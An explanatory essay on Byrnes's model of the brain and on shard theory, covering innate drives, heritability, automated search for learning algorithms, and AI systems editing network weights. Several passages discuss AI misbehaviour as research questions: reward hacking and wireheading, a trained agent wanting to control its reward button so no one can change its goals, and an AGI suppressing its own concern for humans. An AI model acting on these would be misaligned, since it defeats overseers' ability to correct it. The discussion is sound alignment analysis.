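There is some evidence that part of the cortex's specialization may be innate. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) scanned the brains of babies between two and nine months old and found areas of cortex that already responded more to faces than to other things. But even a two-month-old has seen many faces, so the response could be learned. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and the usual face areas did not develop. Experience therefore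 seems to be necessary, even if genes influence where in the cortex the areas form.

A finch experiment is harder to explain away. In *Mind the gap* (2016), Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. Some neurons in the zebra finch auditory cortex register these gaps, and during the learning period they responded selectively to zebra finch song. The paper calls this coding innate. Byrnes could reply that the selectivity comes from circuits elsewhere, or that it only biases what the birds learn. Even so, a cortex-like region seems to have had some useful content that did not come from the tutor.

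### If values are heritable

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection in 2022. He criticised shard theory for assuming, as Byrnes does, that most of the brain learns from scratch. Miller considers this assumption close to the old blank-slate view of the mind, and thinks heritability research refutes it.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people, which gives a rough formula:

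heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlations for some political attitude were 0.6 and 0.4, its heritability would be about 0.4, which is roughly the figure Miller gives for political values in general. He also cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, most of them behavioural, in more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and the family people grew up in typically made little difference.

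Values can be heritable without being innate. Suppose some people are born with a drive that makes other people's approval feel especially good. They may grow up to join more groups, avoid more arguments and hold different political opinions from people who care less about approval. A twin study would find that these opinions were partly heritable, even though no gene specified them. The mice that were especially sensitive to isolation show that ancestry can affect the strength of a social drive.

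Miller argues that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. Instead, it often grows. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Yet this too is compatible with Byrnes's model, in which innate drives keep operating throughout life, because adults are freer than children to act on those drives. Two sisters may have to attend the same family parties as children, but as adults the more sociable one can go out every night while the other stays at home.

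He also objects to the argument that genes cannot attach a drive directly to a learned concept because they contain no information about where in the brain the concept will form. By that logic, he says, genes could not build a spine or a retina either. But a spine develops in much the same place in everyone, so evolution can select genes that build it there. If the neurons for "friend" are in unpredictable places, genes cannot target them by location. Miller would need to show that the concept, or at least its location, is innate.

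Miller's strongest evidence concerns the cortex itself. Studies of twins and brain scans have found genetic influences on how 39 cortical regions connect and on the pattern of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. Miller says this directly contradicts learning from scratch.

Turner replied that it doesn't. Genes can influence which areas get more insulation without hard-coding how to recognise a dog or how boldly to flirt. Similarly, programmers choose how the layers of an artificial network connect, but its weights can start out random. He also saw no reason the reward circuitry couldn't differ between the sexes or change with age.

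Turner's reply is right about Miller's evidence, but it doesn't establish that the cortex starts without content, because we would expect heritable wiring whether genes supply knowledge or only good conditions for learning. Turner acknowledged that if the premise were false, he would start to wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found, and would put less weight on shard theory's account of how values form.

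Miller's objection counts more strongly against the idea that people have only a few crude drives. This is a bigger problem for shard theory, whose main statement describes the innate reward circuitry as crude, than for Byrnes, who expects the Steering Subsystem to be complicated.

### What remains untested

The best-supported part of the model is that innate circuits in the hypothalamus can produce specific social drives, at least in mice. Experiments in finches also provide good evidence that reward signals can depend on learned information. The connection between the two in people is the least tested part. None of these experiments traced a concept like "friend" from the cortex through a Thought Assessor to an innate social reaction.

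Researchers have also not yet confirmed how many assessors a human brain has, or whether most of them are where Byrnes expects. His guess about how shame works is even more speculative. Testing the claim that the whole cortex learns from scratch requires experiments that can distinguish innate content from a head start in learning.

Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. For example, if one species forms lasting pairs and its close relative doesn't, a difference in those circuits might show which innate signals make a partner rewarding. He warns that testing the details without a more unified map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He thinks the work would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

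## Why compare AI training to a lifetime instead of to evolution?

Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, engineers could build AGI another way, perhaps one much more like evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that they probably won't. This is a forecast about how engineers will create AGI, not about what AGI will want.

### Three ingredients of the evolutionary analogy

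Byrnes calls a project evolution-like only if it has three ingredients. First, people write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that automatically searches for an inner algorithm. Second, the search does most of the design. The inner algorithm might, for example, contain a reinforcement learner that plans many moves ahead without the programmers knowing it was there. Third, the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, with no further help from the search. Humans meet this third condition because a person can think through a hard question without any further evolution.

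Byrnes expects AGI to lack at least one of these ingredients, though it could easily have two. Engineers might design a learning algorithm and let a search choose its settings, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. They would understand how the product works because they would have done most of the design. Alternatively, the search might have to keep running as long as the AGI is in use. He considers this likely and compares it to the way people keep learning throughout life.

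This definition is demanding. One commenter called the target a straw man, while another replied that people usually leave the analogy so vague that a critic has to define it first. Under this definition, a project in which a search invented a third of a new learning algorithm wouldn't count as evolution-like, although it would be far from ordinary engineering.

### The genome as source code

Byrnes's replacement compares the genome with a program's source code:

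| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Evolution | The engineers who write the code |
| Human genome | The code repository for training and running an agent |
| Within-lifetime learning | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

His own table begins with the genome, and the top row comes from his accompanying text.

The genome and the repository are both small compared with what they produce. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, while the cortex has more than 100 trillion connections, so Byrnes concludes that people learn almost all their knowledge within their lifetimes. (A reader pointed out that the number of connections isn't the same as the amount of information they store. Byrnes agreed, but thinks the conclusion holds even under very conservative assumptions.) Similarly, the repository for the Pac-Man player contains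 a learning rule and a scoring rule, but nothing about how to escape from a particular corner.

One commenter wanted to put evolution back in the table, paired with competition between code libraries, because companies and researchers copy code that works and abandon code that doesn't. The comparison has some merit, but engineers can also work out why a program fails and rewrite it on purpose, which natural selection can't do with a genome.

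For alignment, the most important question is where the reward function comes from. Byrnes describes two ways people might develop a brain-like AGI. In one, an automated search finds the learning algorithm and the reward calculation together, intertwined in a single black box. In the other, engineers work out the learning algorithm and write their own reward function, starting with something easy and adjusting it by trial and error. He expects the second approach to succeed first, which would leave programmers to decide what the AGI finds rewarding.

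### Who invents learning algorithms?

Engineers have often borrowed designs from nature without imitating the evolutionary process that produced them. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't build thousands of random aircraft and create new designs from the best performers. Chemists working on artificial photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to use in a particular position. Byrnes expects AGI researchers to work in much the same way, combining theory, borrowed ideas, and trial and error.

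A commenter objected that machine learning already differs from these fields because its successes depend on enormous automated searches. Byrnes conceded that arguments from precedent have limits. He also granted that machine learning researchers would probably think of imitating evolution if it were the best method, while roboticists probably would not.

Byrnes has a closer precedent in learning algorithms themselves. As of 2021, people had invented every well-known one, including temporal-difference learning, and he thinks there was a good reason. Automated search works best for algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write. An image classifier is both, since it can label thousands of pictures a second and has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer, which limits how many can be tested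 in a search. It also rests on fairly simple principles that people can work with, such as expecting to see again what one has seen before.

Researchers had already begun to automate this work when Byrnes wrote. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a search that finds an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict. A commenter cited another search, published by Co-Reyes and colleagues in 2021, that had arrived at temporal-difference learning. Byrnes answered that this search had only chosen a formula for the loss. By his calculation it had at most 2¹⁰⁴ candidates, so its choice contained at most 104 bits of information. People had to supply the thousands of lines of code around it, and they had deliberately included temporal-difference learning among the candidates. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reports that searches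 with very little human structure built in had still not beaten hand-made algorithms.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a learning rule that Google DeepMind found by automated search. The search starts with a neural network, the meta-network, whose weights are random. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and calculates the loss that the agent learns from. At first, agents learn nothing useful this way. A large population of agents trains under the meta-network, each in its own environment, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. Researchers can then use the finished rule to train new agents in games that were not used in the search.

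The agents also make some predictions whose meaning DiscoRL's search determined, whereas a person designing an algorithm by hand would decide that a number stands for, say, expected reward. The researchers had to study these predictions afterwards to learn what they meant. Some turned out to predict large rewards, and others predicted how random the agent's choices would soon be.

One version of the rule came from a search on 57 Atari games and did well on two other collections of games. A later version, Disco103, came from a search on all three collections. On a range of benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing algorithms, and it improved as the researchers added more varied environments.

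DiscoRL seriously weakens Byrnes's argument from precedent, which relied on automated searches not having produced state-of-the-art learning algorithms, because its search produced one. It also weakens his argument about time. He reasoned that if a search had to run each candidate from scratch all the way to AGI, each trial would probably take weeks or months, and the programmers would lose patience long before the search had gathered enough information to design anything new. But the DiscoRL rule also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than those in the search. A search can therefore test candidates on small, quick agents and use the best one on larger agents, though nobody knows whether this would work all the way to AGI.

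People still designed much of DiscoRL. They decided that the agents would make predictions, that a loss would train them, and that a neural network would calculate the loss. The search supplied the part that an engineer would normally write as an equation. That part is much harder to read than the formula that Co-Reyes and colleagues found, so DiscoRL falls somewhere between Byrnes's two routes.

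It can also behave in ways that are hard to anticipate. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on cooperative tasks, although the search had used only single-agent environments. In one task, two cooks deliver soup in a cramped simulated kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard hand-made method, scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation task, however, a Disco103 team improved greatly even though the agent under study had become slightly worse when paired with its partner's untrained version. The team improved because the partner had learned and the two had adapted to each other.

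### Learning that never stops

Byrnes also argues that an AGI would have to keep learning while it works, no matter who wrote its learning algorithm. Someone who starts a job repairing bicycles soon learns thousands of connected facts, such as what a loose chain looks like and how it feels to the rider, and each one makes others easier to learn. Byrnes thinks an AGI would have to learn in the same way, building up new concepts in the first half of a hard task and relying on them in the second half. Its learning algorithm would be part of its thinking, so the trained network could not be the AGI by itself.

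GPT-3, the OpenAI language model Byrnes used as his example, worked differently. Training changed its weights. During use, the weights stayed fixed and only its activations changed, which are the temporary numbers a network calculates as it processes text. An AGI of this kind would need one way of building knowledge during training and a completely different one during use. "We have to solve the same problem twice!" Byrnes writes, and he expects engineers to prefer solving it once.

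He called this probably the weakest part of his case-by-case argument, because a search could conceivably produce an algorithm that already knows a lot and can also keep learning. He doubted this would happen, partly because of incentives. A system that has to read a biology textbook and answer quiz questions can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology. The more it knows at the start, the less pressure there is on it to become a good learner. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to store a textbook's worth of knowledge.

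Language models nevertheless do learn, up to a point, from the text in their context window, which is all the text a model can take into account at once. Examples in it can teach the model a task without changing its weights. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, measured this in a small model on six tasks, such as naming capitals and translating English words into French. The model's average accuracy rose from 0.3% with no examples to 89.3% with 16. Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, produced this ability while training the model to predict text, so an automated search has designed a learning algorithm of a sort.

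Byrnes acknowledged this in a note he added to the post, but he thinks it is the wrong kind of learning for an AGI. He compares it to seeing a banana hat for the first time. People understand the hat at once by combining what they know about bananas and hats. They can't learn linear algebra that way, because it involves too many new concepts that build on each other.

The figures from Skianis and Likas fit his reading fairly well. Most of the French words had presumably appeared in their model's pretraining data, so the examples mainly had to specify the task, and going from 16 examples to 32 raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. But a small model's results on simple tasks are poor evidence of what larger models can do. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Some argue that the model in effect performs gradient descent within its activations, which would make the process much more like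 real learning.

One commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on whether a reasonably efficient AGI could do without changing its own weights after training. The commenter thought it could, since it might keep its knowledge in an external memory that it reads and writes. Byrnes doubted this, because a growing pile of notes gets harder to search and use. He suspected that an AI wouldn't be much help with alignment research unless it could add to its own organised knowledge, for instance by learning that someone had already tried an idea without success.

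*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides a small test of this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each tried to improve a program that trains language models, with up to 100 experiments for each goal. In the simplest arrangement, the AI changed one thing at a time and could consult a record of all its earlier experiments, including the failures. One goal was to shrink a language model with 50 million weights while keeping its prediction error within a set limit. Both AIs got it down to about 15 million. A written record was evidently enough for a hundred experiments of about ten minutes each, though years of research on one problem would be a much harder test.

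Byrnes also suggested in 2021 that someone might turn a model like GPT-3 into an AGI by finding a way to move information from its activations into its weights. AI systems can now do a version of this. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) credits the idea to a group at MIT, which described in November 2026 how a language model can read and write another network's weights directly. Skianis and Likas used this method to build the effect of their 16 examples into the small model permanently. The edited models were about as accurate as the original with the examples in its prompt, but they were fragile. After edits by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, accuracy fell to 13% when the question was reworded, whereas the original model with the examples scored 89%.

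The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited its own weights and raised its score on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, although it withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions.

If such methods mature, AI systems will fit the comparison with a lifetime much better than GPT-3 did. One commenter expected a complication, because training might itself discover the rule by which an AGI keeps changing its weights. An automated search would then have produced that rule, much as evolution produced the brain's learning rule.

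### The running cost of a black box

Byrnes also argues that a black box would be slow. A neural network of a given design performs nearly the same low-level operations whatever it has learned, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. If it needs to sort a list, training has to build a sorting method out of those multiplications, and the result will be far slower than ordinary sorting software. Engineers who understood an AGI's learning algorithm could instead write each part in the form that runs best on a computer chip. Byrnes thinks their version might be orders of magnitude faster.

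A commenter replied that a well-chosen network could run almost any useful algorithm with much less than a tenfold slowdown. Neither had measurements. Developers have since avoided part of the problem by letting language models write and run ordinary code. The models that edited weights for Skianis and Likas, for example, worked in Python, so they could sort a list with a single command.

Byrnes imagined a "superintelligent compiler" that could read a trained network, understand it and rewrite it as efficient software, but he didn't expect one before AGI. Weight-space programming is still far less powerful than that, but it shows that AI systems can make some sense of trained networks. In the MIT work, according to The Rio Times, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a test of 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. A language model also wrote game-playing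 networks, starting with every weight at zero. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, they played better than networks that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had trained for 100 million steps. Byrnes had assumed that such networks would come from training, so deliberate design may be able to do more than he expected.

### When the engineers are AIs

AI systems have also started to share the role that Byrnes gave to human engineers. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that a language model discovered and wrote a training algorithm called DiscoPOP through successive generations of proposals in 2024. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar search for whole update rules. Its designers excluded the standard mechanisms, so Byrnes's 2021 objection that designers had put the answer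 among the candidates does not apply. After some tuning of their settings, the new rules were competitive on several benchmarks.

These projects borrow evolution's cycle of variation and selection, but the variations come from a language model trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning rather than from random mutation. The product is also ordinary code, which people can inspect.

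AI agents are still inconsistent at improving training algorithms. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research projects and asked them to improve each one's training algorithm. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like settings and running time but not the learning procedure. The 122 that changed the learning procedure did better, averaging 0.226 against 0.126 on a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is the best possible result. Agents that put more effort into reasoning were much more likely to change the learning procedure.

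In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a conventional search that could only tune settings came last, behind all six methods led by Claude Opus 5. Byrnes had expected automated search to be useful mainly for this kind of tuning. AI systems now do more, but largely by working as engineers do, proposing a change, testing it, and using the result to choose the next one. His forecast of deliberate design therefore looks better than his assumption that humans would do the designing. Who does the designing could matter for safety, because people may not understand a learning algorithm that an AI designed, even if they can read the code.

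### What remains of the evolutionary analogy

In 2021, Byrnes wrote that he had no idea which of his two routes to brain-like AGI would be easier to make safe, and that both involved very difficult problems. Replying to a comment, he explained that a mismatch can arise between natural selection and the brain it produced, or inside the brain, where the cortex may learn to pursue something other than what the brainstem's rewards were for. He was more worried about the second, which has a counterpart in an AGI whose programmers wrote the reward function. "I don't think it's an easier problem, just different," he wrote.

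People who like the evolutionary analogy often defend a much narrower claim than the one he attacked. One commenter agreed that natural selection is a poor model of how people will make AGI, but considered it a good model of how an AI could acquire unintended goals. On this view, humans show that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a mind that wants it, which is true whether or not evolution and AI training work in the same way.

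Critics reply that the mechanism matters if the example is to teach anything about AI. Brains never learned from fitness, whereas a reinforcement learner receives its score throughout training, so one might expect its goals to match the score more closely. (Pope makes a related argument about where human values come from.)

The small claim still holds despite this reply, because a single counterexample refutes the idea that a system must want whatever its training selected for. But researchers can't use the claim to estimate how likely a mismatch is in an AI, or how bad it would be. For that, they have to look at the training itself. Even a direct and frequent training signal doesn't guarantee a match, as the example of the Pac-Man player drawn to corners shows.

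## Where does this view agree and disagree with shard theory?

Shard theory starts from almost the same picture of the brain as Byrnes, and it also compares AI training with a lifetime of learning. Yet Pope is much more hopeful about AI. Comparing the two views helps identify which step in Byrnes's argument leads to his pessimism.

### How reward builds a shard

Shard theory assumes that the cortex starts life with very little useful content, that it learns to predict what the senses will detect next, and that it also learns by reinforcement from innate rewards. Byrnes shares all three assumptions. When Filan went through them with Pope on AXRP, Pope added that babies seem to look at faces more than at other things, which affects what they later learn about.

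Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who enjoys juice. Suppose he grabs a pouch in front of him and gets juice in his mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and learning strengthens the thoughts that came just before it, including the decision to reach for the pouch. On another day the pouch is to one side, so he has to turn before grabbing it, and the reward strengthens the turning too. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) recounts that he eventually learns to go looking for the pouch. By then he has a juice shard, a group of learned influences that become active when juice is nearby or on his mind and that favour whatever led to juice in the past.

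Pope and Turner describe the shard as bidding for plans. When the baby is deciding what to do, the juice shard makes it more likely to choose plans that involve juice, while other shards favor other things. The shard doesn't have to plan. LawrenceC (2022), in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, explains that if remembering juice has tended to produce plans that led to juice, learning will strengthen the habit of remembering it at the right moment. This process doesn't strengthen tactics that the baby has never tried.

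The brain may use a very crude method to decide which thoughts get credit for a reward. *Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview of the subject, suggests that when a reward arrives, the brain might strengthen everything it was doing over the last 30 seconds, except what it was already doing before that. This would also strengthen a baby's random twitches. But twitching doesn't reliably lead to sweets, so the baby would at most develop an odd tic, while anything that helps even slightly would grow stronger over time. The overview therefore predicts that a simple learner will end up with desires for many different things that tended to accompany reward.

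In Byrnes's model, reward corrects a prediction, and that prediction helps determine which thoughts persist. Shard theorists usually omit the prediction and say that reward strengthens thoughts directly. The two views are closer than this suggests, because Pope also accepts that people learn predictors of reward, which then act as rewards.

### Human lives as evidence about AI

In 2022, Pope used this account of learning to argue that we can learn much more about AI from people's lives than from their evolution. A person's values depend directly on how their brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what happens to them. Evolution affects those values only by shaping the brain's learning algorithm and rewards. Pope argues that if we already knew a particular person's learning algorithm and rewards, knowing how these evolved wouldn't help us predict that person's values.

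He shares some of his reasons with Byrnes, whose 2021 post he cites. He adds that the genome has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a modern neural network, and that this number has a large effect on how a network learns. Lifetimes also provide more evidence, because the human species evolved only once, whereas billions of people have formed values, each with slightly different rewards and experiences.

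His most important argument is that evolution could not have made people care about genetic fitness. Natural selection can favour a trait only if some individuals have more of it than others. No early human had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could care about it more than the rest. Turner makes the same point about reward, which can strengthen a thought only if someone has it. Humans do come to care about sweets and other people, which are easy to notice.

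If Pope is right, contraception shows what happens when a learner has no concept of the intended goal. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about honesty and helpfulness before anyone starts to reward them. This removes one reason to expect failure, but it doesn't show that they will adopt the intended goal, because the same text also gives them concepts of many other goals.

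Pope estimated that about 60% of the evidence on how an AI's goals would relate to its training signal should come from human learning, 4% from evolution, and the rest from fields such as economics and machine learning. He said he hadn't thought very deeply about these figures, and he later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning. He thinks human learning suggests a fairly direct connection between what people found rewarding and what they end up wanting. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't want a future without them, even if given enormous power.

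One reader of Pope's post imagined a snake with human-level intelligence that grew up in human society and took chemistry classes. Pope replied that it would probably come to value very different things from humans, because it wouldn't have human-like reward circuitry. He said his percentages were about how useful different evidence is for forecasting AI, rather than where human values come from.

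Byrnes would agree about the snake, and for him it illustrates the main problem with AGI. An AGI is in the snake's position unless programmers write a suitable reward function. The example also weakens Pope's argument from the number of people. Since people all have fairly similar innate rewards, we can learn from billions of human lives how values vary with upbringing, but much less about a mind with a very different reward function.

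### What shard theory took from Byrnes

Shard theorists credit Byrnes with much of their neuroscience. Turner describes his post *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* as related to Byrnes's work on symbol grounding, and in it he applies the same reasoning to the fear of death. He argues that it would be hard for the genome to locate "death" in a human brain, for much the same reasons that it is hard for researchers to locate "tree" in a trained neural network. He infers that genes can't directly wire in that fear, or many other values and biases.

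During the discussion of Miller's critique, a commenter called shard theory "mostly a sexy name" for Byrnes's picture of drives in the brain, with some added claims about AI. Turner agreed that the theory "inherits an enormous amount" from Byrnes, and mentioned many private conversations with him in the spring of 2022. Turner knew of no disagreement between them about neuroscience. But he thought shard theory emphasized different things, including how shards bargain with each other, how people come to reflect on themselves, and how something people first want as a means becomes an end. He also expected it to apply to AI systems more generally.

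Pope also relies on Byrnes. When Filan asked why anyone should believe the assumptions about the brain, Pope first pointed to Byrnes's series of posts. The two camps' agreement about the brain is therefore not independent support for either camp.

### Why a trained agent might not want reward

In 2022, Turner argued that an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward. Many people talk as though it must, and Turner himself still believed that it must after writing a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He noted that Byrnes had already made part of the point when he observed that even experts sometimes talk loosely as if agents planned to maximise their future reward.

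Suppose someone trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot is mostly thinking about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those thoughts. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that it could press the button itself. Turner argues that it won't press the button to reward itself, because it judges this plan by what it already wants, which is for the rubbish to be in the bin. Pressing the button would make it want to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay on the floor.

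That conclusion is only partly reassuring. Pope remarked that such an AI would probably still want to control the button so that no one could use it to change what the AI wants.

Byrnes gives a similar explanation for not wanting to take cocaine. He knows he would become addicted and doesn't want to be an addict, so he has avoided it all his life. In the discussion under LawrenceC's summary, he suggests that developers could raise a young AGI in a "wirehead-proof crib", where it couldn't wirehead (trigger its own reward directly). Once it had enough foresight, it could avoid wireheading on its own.

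LawrenceC countered that training an AI on more kinds of task should increasingly favour one that aims at reward itself. An AI that learns only a few tasks might come to want something that merely accompanies reward, such as tidy floors, but fewer things accompany reward in every task as the variety grows. Byrnes answered that developers don't want this to happen and would keep changing the training to prevent it, and that no AI ever gets to try everything. A reply in the same discussion still called reward hacking quite likely by default, although far from inevitable.

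A defender of Turner's view then gave the example of a program that plays the video game StarCraft. A glitch might give the program a million points if it performed 300 precise actions in a row. Training would not teach it to do this in any realistic amount of time, because it learns only from what it has done. The defender estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents would mainly pursue something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that they would care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

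Turner wrote his 2022 argument mainly for algorithms that strengthen actions directly, without a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* mentions the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Brain-like AGI would plan, so Turner's argument may not apply to it. Byrnes's cocaine example is more relevant here because it depends on an agent that can foresee how a reward would change it.

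The evidence from people is mixed, because some do take cocaine. In the comments on Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader expects that many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably. Another compares wireheading to obesity, which has spread as food has become far more rewarding.

### How specific are the innate drives?

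LawrenceC's summary described a seemingly large disagreement about the brain. According to the summary, Byrnes's Steering Subsystem contains innate social instincts and complex drives such as disgust and awe, whereas in shard theory genes supply only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli. Under shard theory, for instance, a baby would have to learn to listen to authority.

Byrnes replied that this was confused, because he more or less accepts the shard theorists' list. He considers the disgust reaction innate but most of its triggers learned, and he thought awe was probably similar. He wrote that a child could learn, without help from genes designed for the purpose, not to annoy a girl who might beat her up. He suspected that some simple innate reactions also contribute to status hierarchies, but he didn't know which.

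The remaining disagreement is over how complicated the innate rewards are. Byrnes expects them to be complicated and to change with age, as sex drive does at puberty. On AXRP, Pope first said that innate behaviours are probably not much more complicated than recoiling from a hot stove, but later in the interview he allowed genes a much larger role.

One of Pope's examples comes from a rat experiment that Byrnes had analysed. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that made their bodies react as if they were dangerously short of salt. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope and Byrnes both think that the rats had learned to predict the taste of salt, and that an innate circuit made this prediction attractive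 when salt was needed. Strengthening whatever had led to reward couldn't by itself have produced this behaviour.

Filan asked how simple rewards could explain traits such as how often people pray, if genes affect them. Pope suggested that genes might determine how rewarding someone finds the feeling of awe. Awe doesn't form in a fixed place in the cortex, but it might have a recognisable pattern of electrical activity across the whole brain, which an innate circuit could detect. Learning could then connect this signal to the person's more detailed concepts. Byrnes says something very similar about Thought Assessors.

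The two men draw different lessons for AI from this shared account. Pope thinks human values are surprisingly robust to changes in how people learn. He notes that blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people, although their experiences are quite different and evolution probably didn't prepare the brain specially for blindness. People who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth also behave much like everyone else.

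These examples are good evidence that people can reach similar values through different experiences and with very different brains. But blindness changes the input a brain learns from, and a missing hemisphere mainly removes part of the Learning Subsystem. Neither has to change the hypothalamus or brainstem much, so Byrnes would expect the person's values to be similar. To test his concern, we would need people who grew up with ordinary experiences but very different innate rewards.

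### Many shards or one planner?

In Byrnes's model, each thought gets a single overall valence. Shard theorists emphasize the situation more. Filan mentions people who keep Oreos out of sight because they know they would eat them. If someone attached a fixed value to Oreos and another to fitness, hiding the Oreos would be pointless. Pope explains that thinking about health activates different shards than seeing an Oreo does. The health shards can keep people from eating Oreos by leading them to put the Oreos out of sight.

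Byrnes's model can also explain the hidden biscuits. The thought of eating an Oreo might have a much higher valence when one is on the table than when someone is planning the week's shopping. He agrees that agents of the kind he studies tend to have "a big mess of desires and aversions" that don't fit together neatly. In his comment on the overview, he called some descriptions of shards misleading because they made shards sound too much like people, but he wasn't sure this mattered.

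He also objected to the word "values" and preferred "desires". Shard theorists use "values" for anything learned that steers a person's decisions, however trivial. One of them described having a value against taking COVID tests, because an earlier positive test had led to days of isolation. Most people would call that an aversion. The choice of word can matter when a theory is presented as an explanation of human values, since many readers will think of justice or kindness.

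Shard theorists disagree about how clever a shard can be. *Shard Theory* describes large shards as plotting against each other. It gives the example of someone who turns down a place at a prestigious law school because they fear that success there would make them more selfish, and it explains that their other shards have joined forces to stop the selfish one from growing. Turner, by contrast, estimates that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does.

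Pope cites an experiment in which a simulated agent learned to find cheese in a maze. The walls changed from one maze to the next, but during training the cheese was always near the top right. When researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still often went to the top right. Turner's group examined the trained network and found two influences that depended on the situation, one drawing the agent towards the top right and the other drawing it towards cheese when cheese was nearby.

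This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce several context-dependent desires, even when the designers intended one. It doesn't show what happens in a much more capable agent that makes long-term plans. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* argues that shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which might make human values less dependent on the situation. Filan offered his own veganism as an example, since it comes from an abstract principle that he applies to every menu he reads. Pope thought this was unusual, and suggested that people learn to prefer consistent beliefs, which can lead them to extend their moral concern to animals.

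### Would an AGI erase some of its own desires?

*Shard Theory* argues that alignment doesn't have to succeed completely, because an AGI with many desires may have some that are good for people. Suppose training gives an AGI a few shards that care about people, along with many strange ones. As the AGI becomes more intelligent, those few shards would bargain for what people want. Even a small share of the resources that the AGI could eventually control might be enormous.

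Byrnes's main criticism is that the AGI might change itself. People often try to get rid of desires they don't approve of, such as a craving for junk food or a tendency to be cruel, and they can do so without brain surgery. An AGI that wanted to become more consistent might similarly suppress some of its desires, possibly including a concern for human welfare. He compares this to philosophers who accept a repugnant conclusion to keep a tidy theory.

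One commenter found this worrying because they expected that, in the AGI's place, they would keep a few large ambitions, such as having a positive impact or becoming rich, and discard wishes like eating well or taking revenge. The ambitions they would keep looked the most like trying to maximise something.

The shard theory side answered that developers might be able to influence how an AGI's desires interact, just as they influence which desires it forms. Byrnes agreed that the same learning algorithm probably produces both ordinary desires and desires about desires, but he expected the second kind to be harder to train. Developers can reasonably guess what an AGI is thinking when it is looking at something, and reward it accordingly, but they would need very good tools for reading its thoughts when it is reflecting on its own desires. He called the idea promising but said it needed more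 research.

The overview's heroin example supports Byrnes here. It says that people avoid the drug because their other desires would suffer if a desire for heroin took over. In this case, most of a person's desires prevent another from gaining influence. The same could happen to an AGI's concern for people if its other desires were stronger and conflicted with it, so the overview needs to give some reason to expect bargaining instead of suppression.

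Pope used to think that shards would eventually make every trade that benefited them all, so the agent would act as if it had one consistent goal. By June 2023 he considered this far too difficult to compute, because the agent would have to predict which situations it would face and how much each shard should count in them. This difficulty makes an AGI less likely to become perfectly consistent. But an AGI might still find it quite easy to get rid of one inconvenient desire, as people sometimes do.

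### How much does training have to get right?

Pope also thinks a wider range of AI values would be acceptable. He says on AXRP that developers don't need to reproduce any particular person's values exactly, as long as the AI wants to go on being good. A person can sincerely want to do the right thing without knowing what that requires in a difficult case, and this wish is much simpler than a full description of human values.

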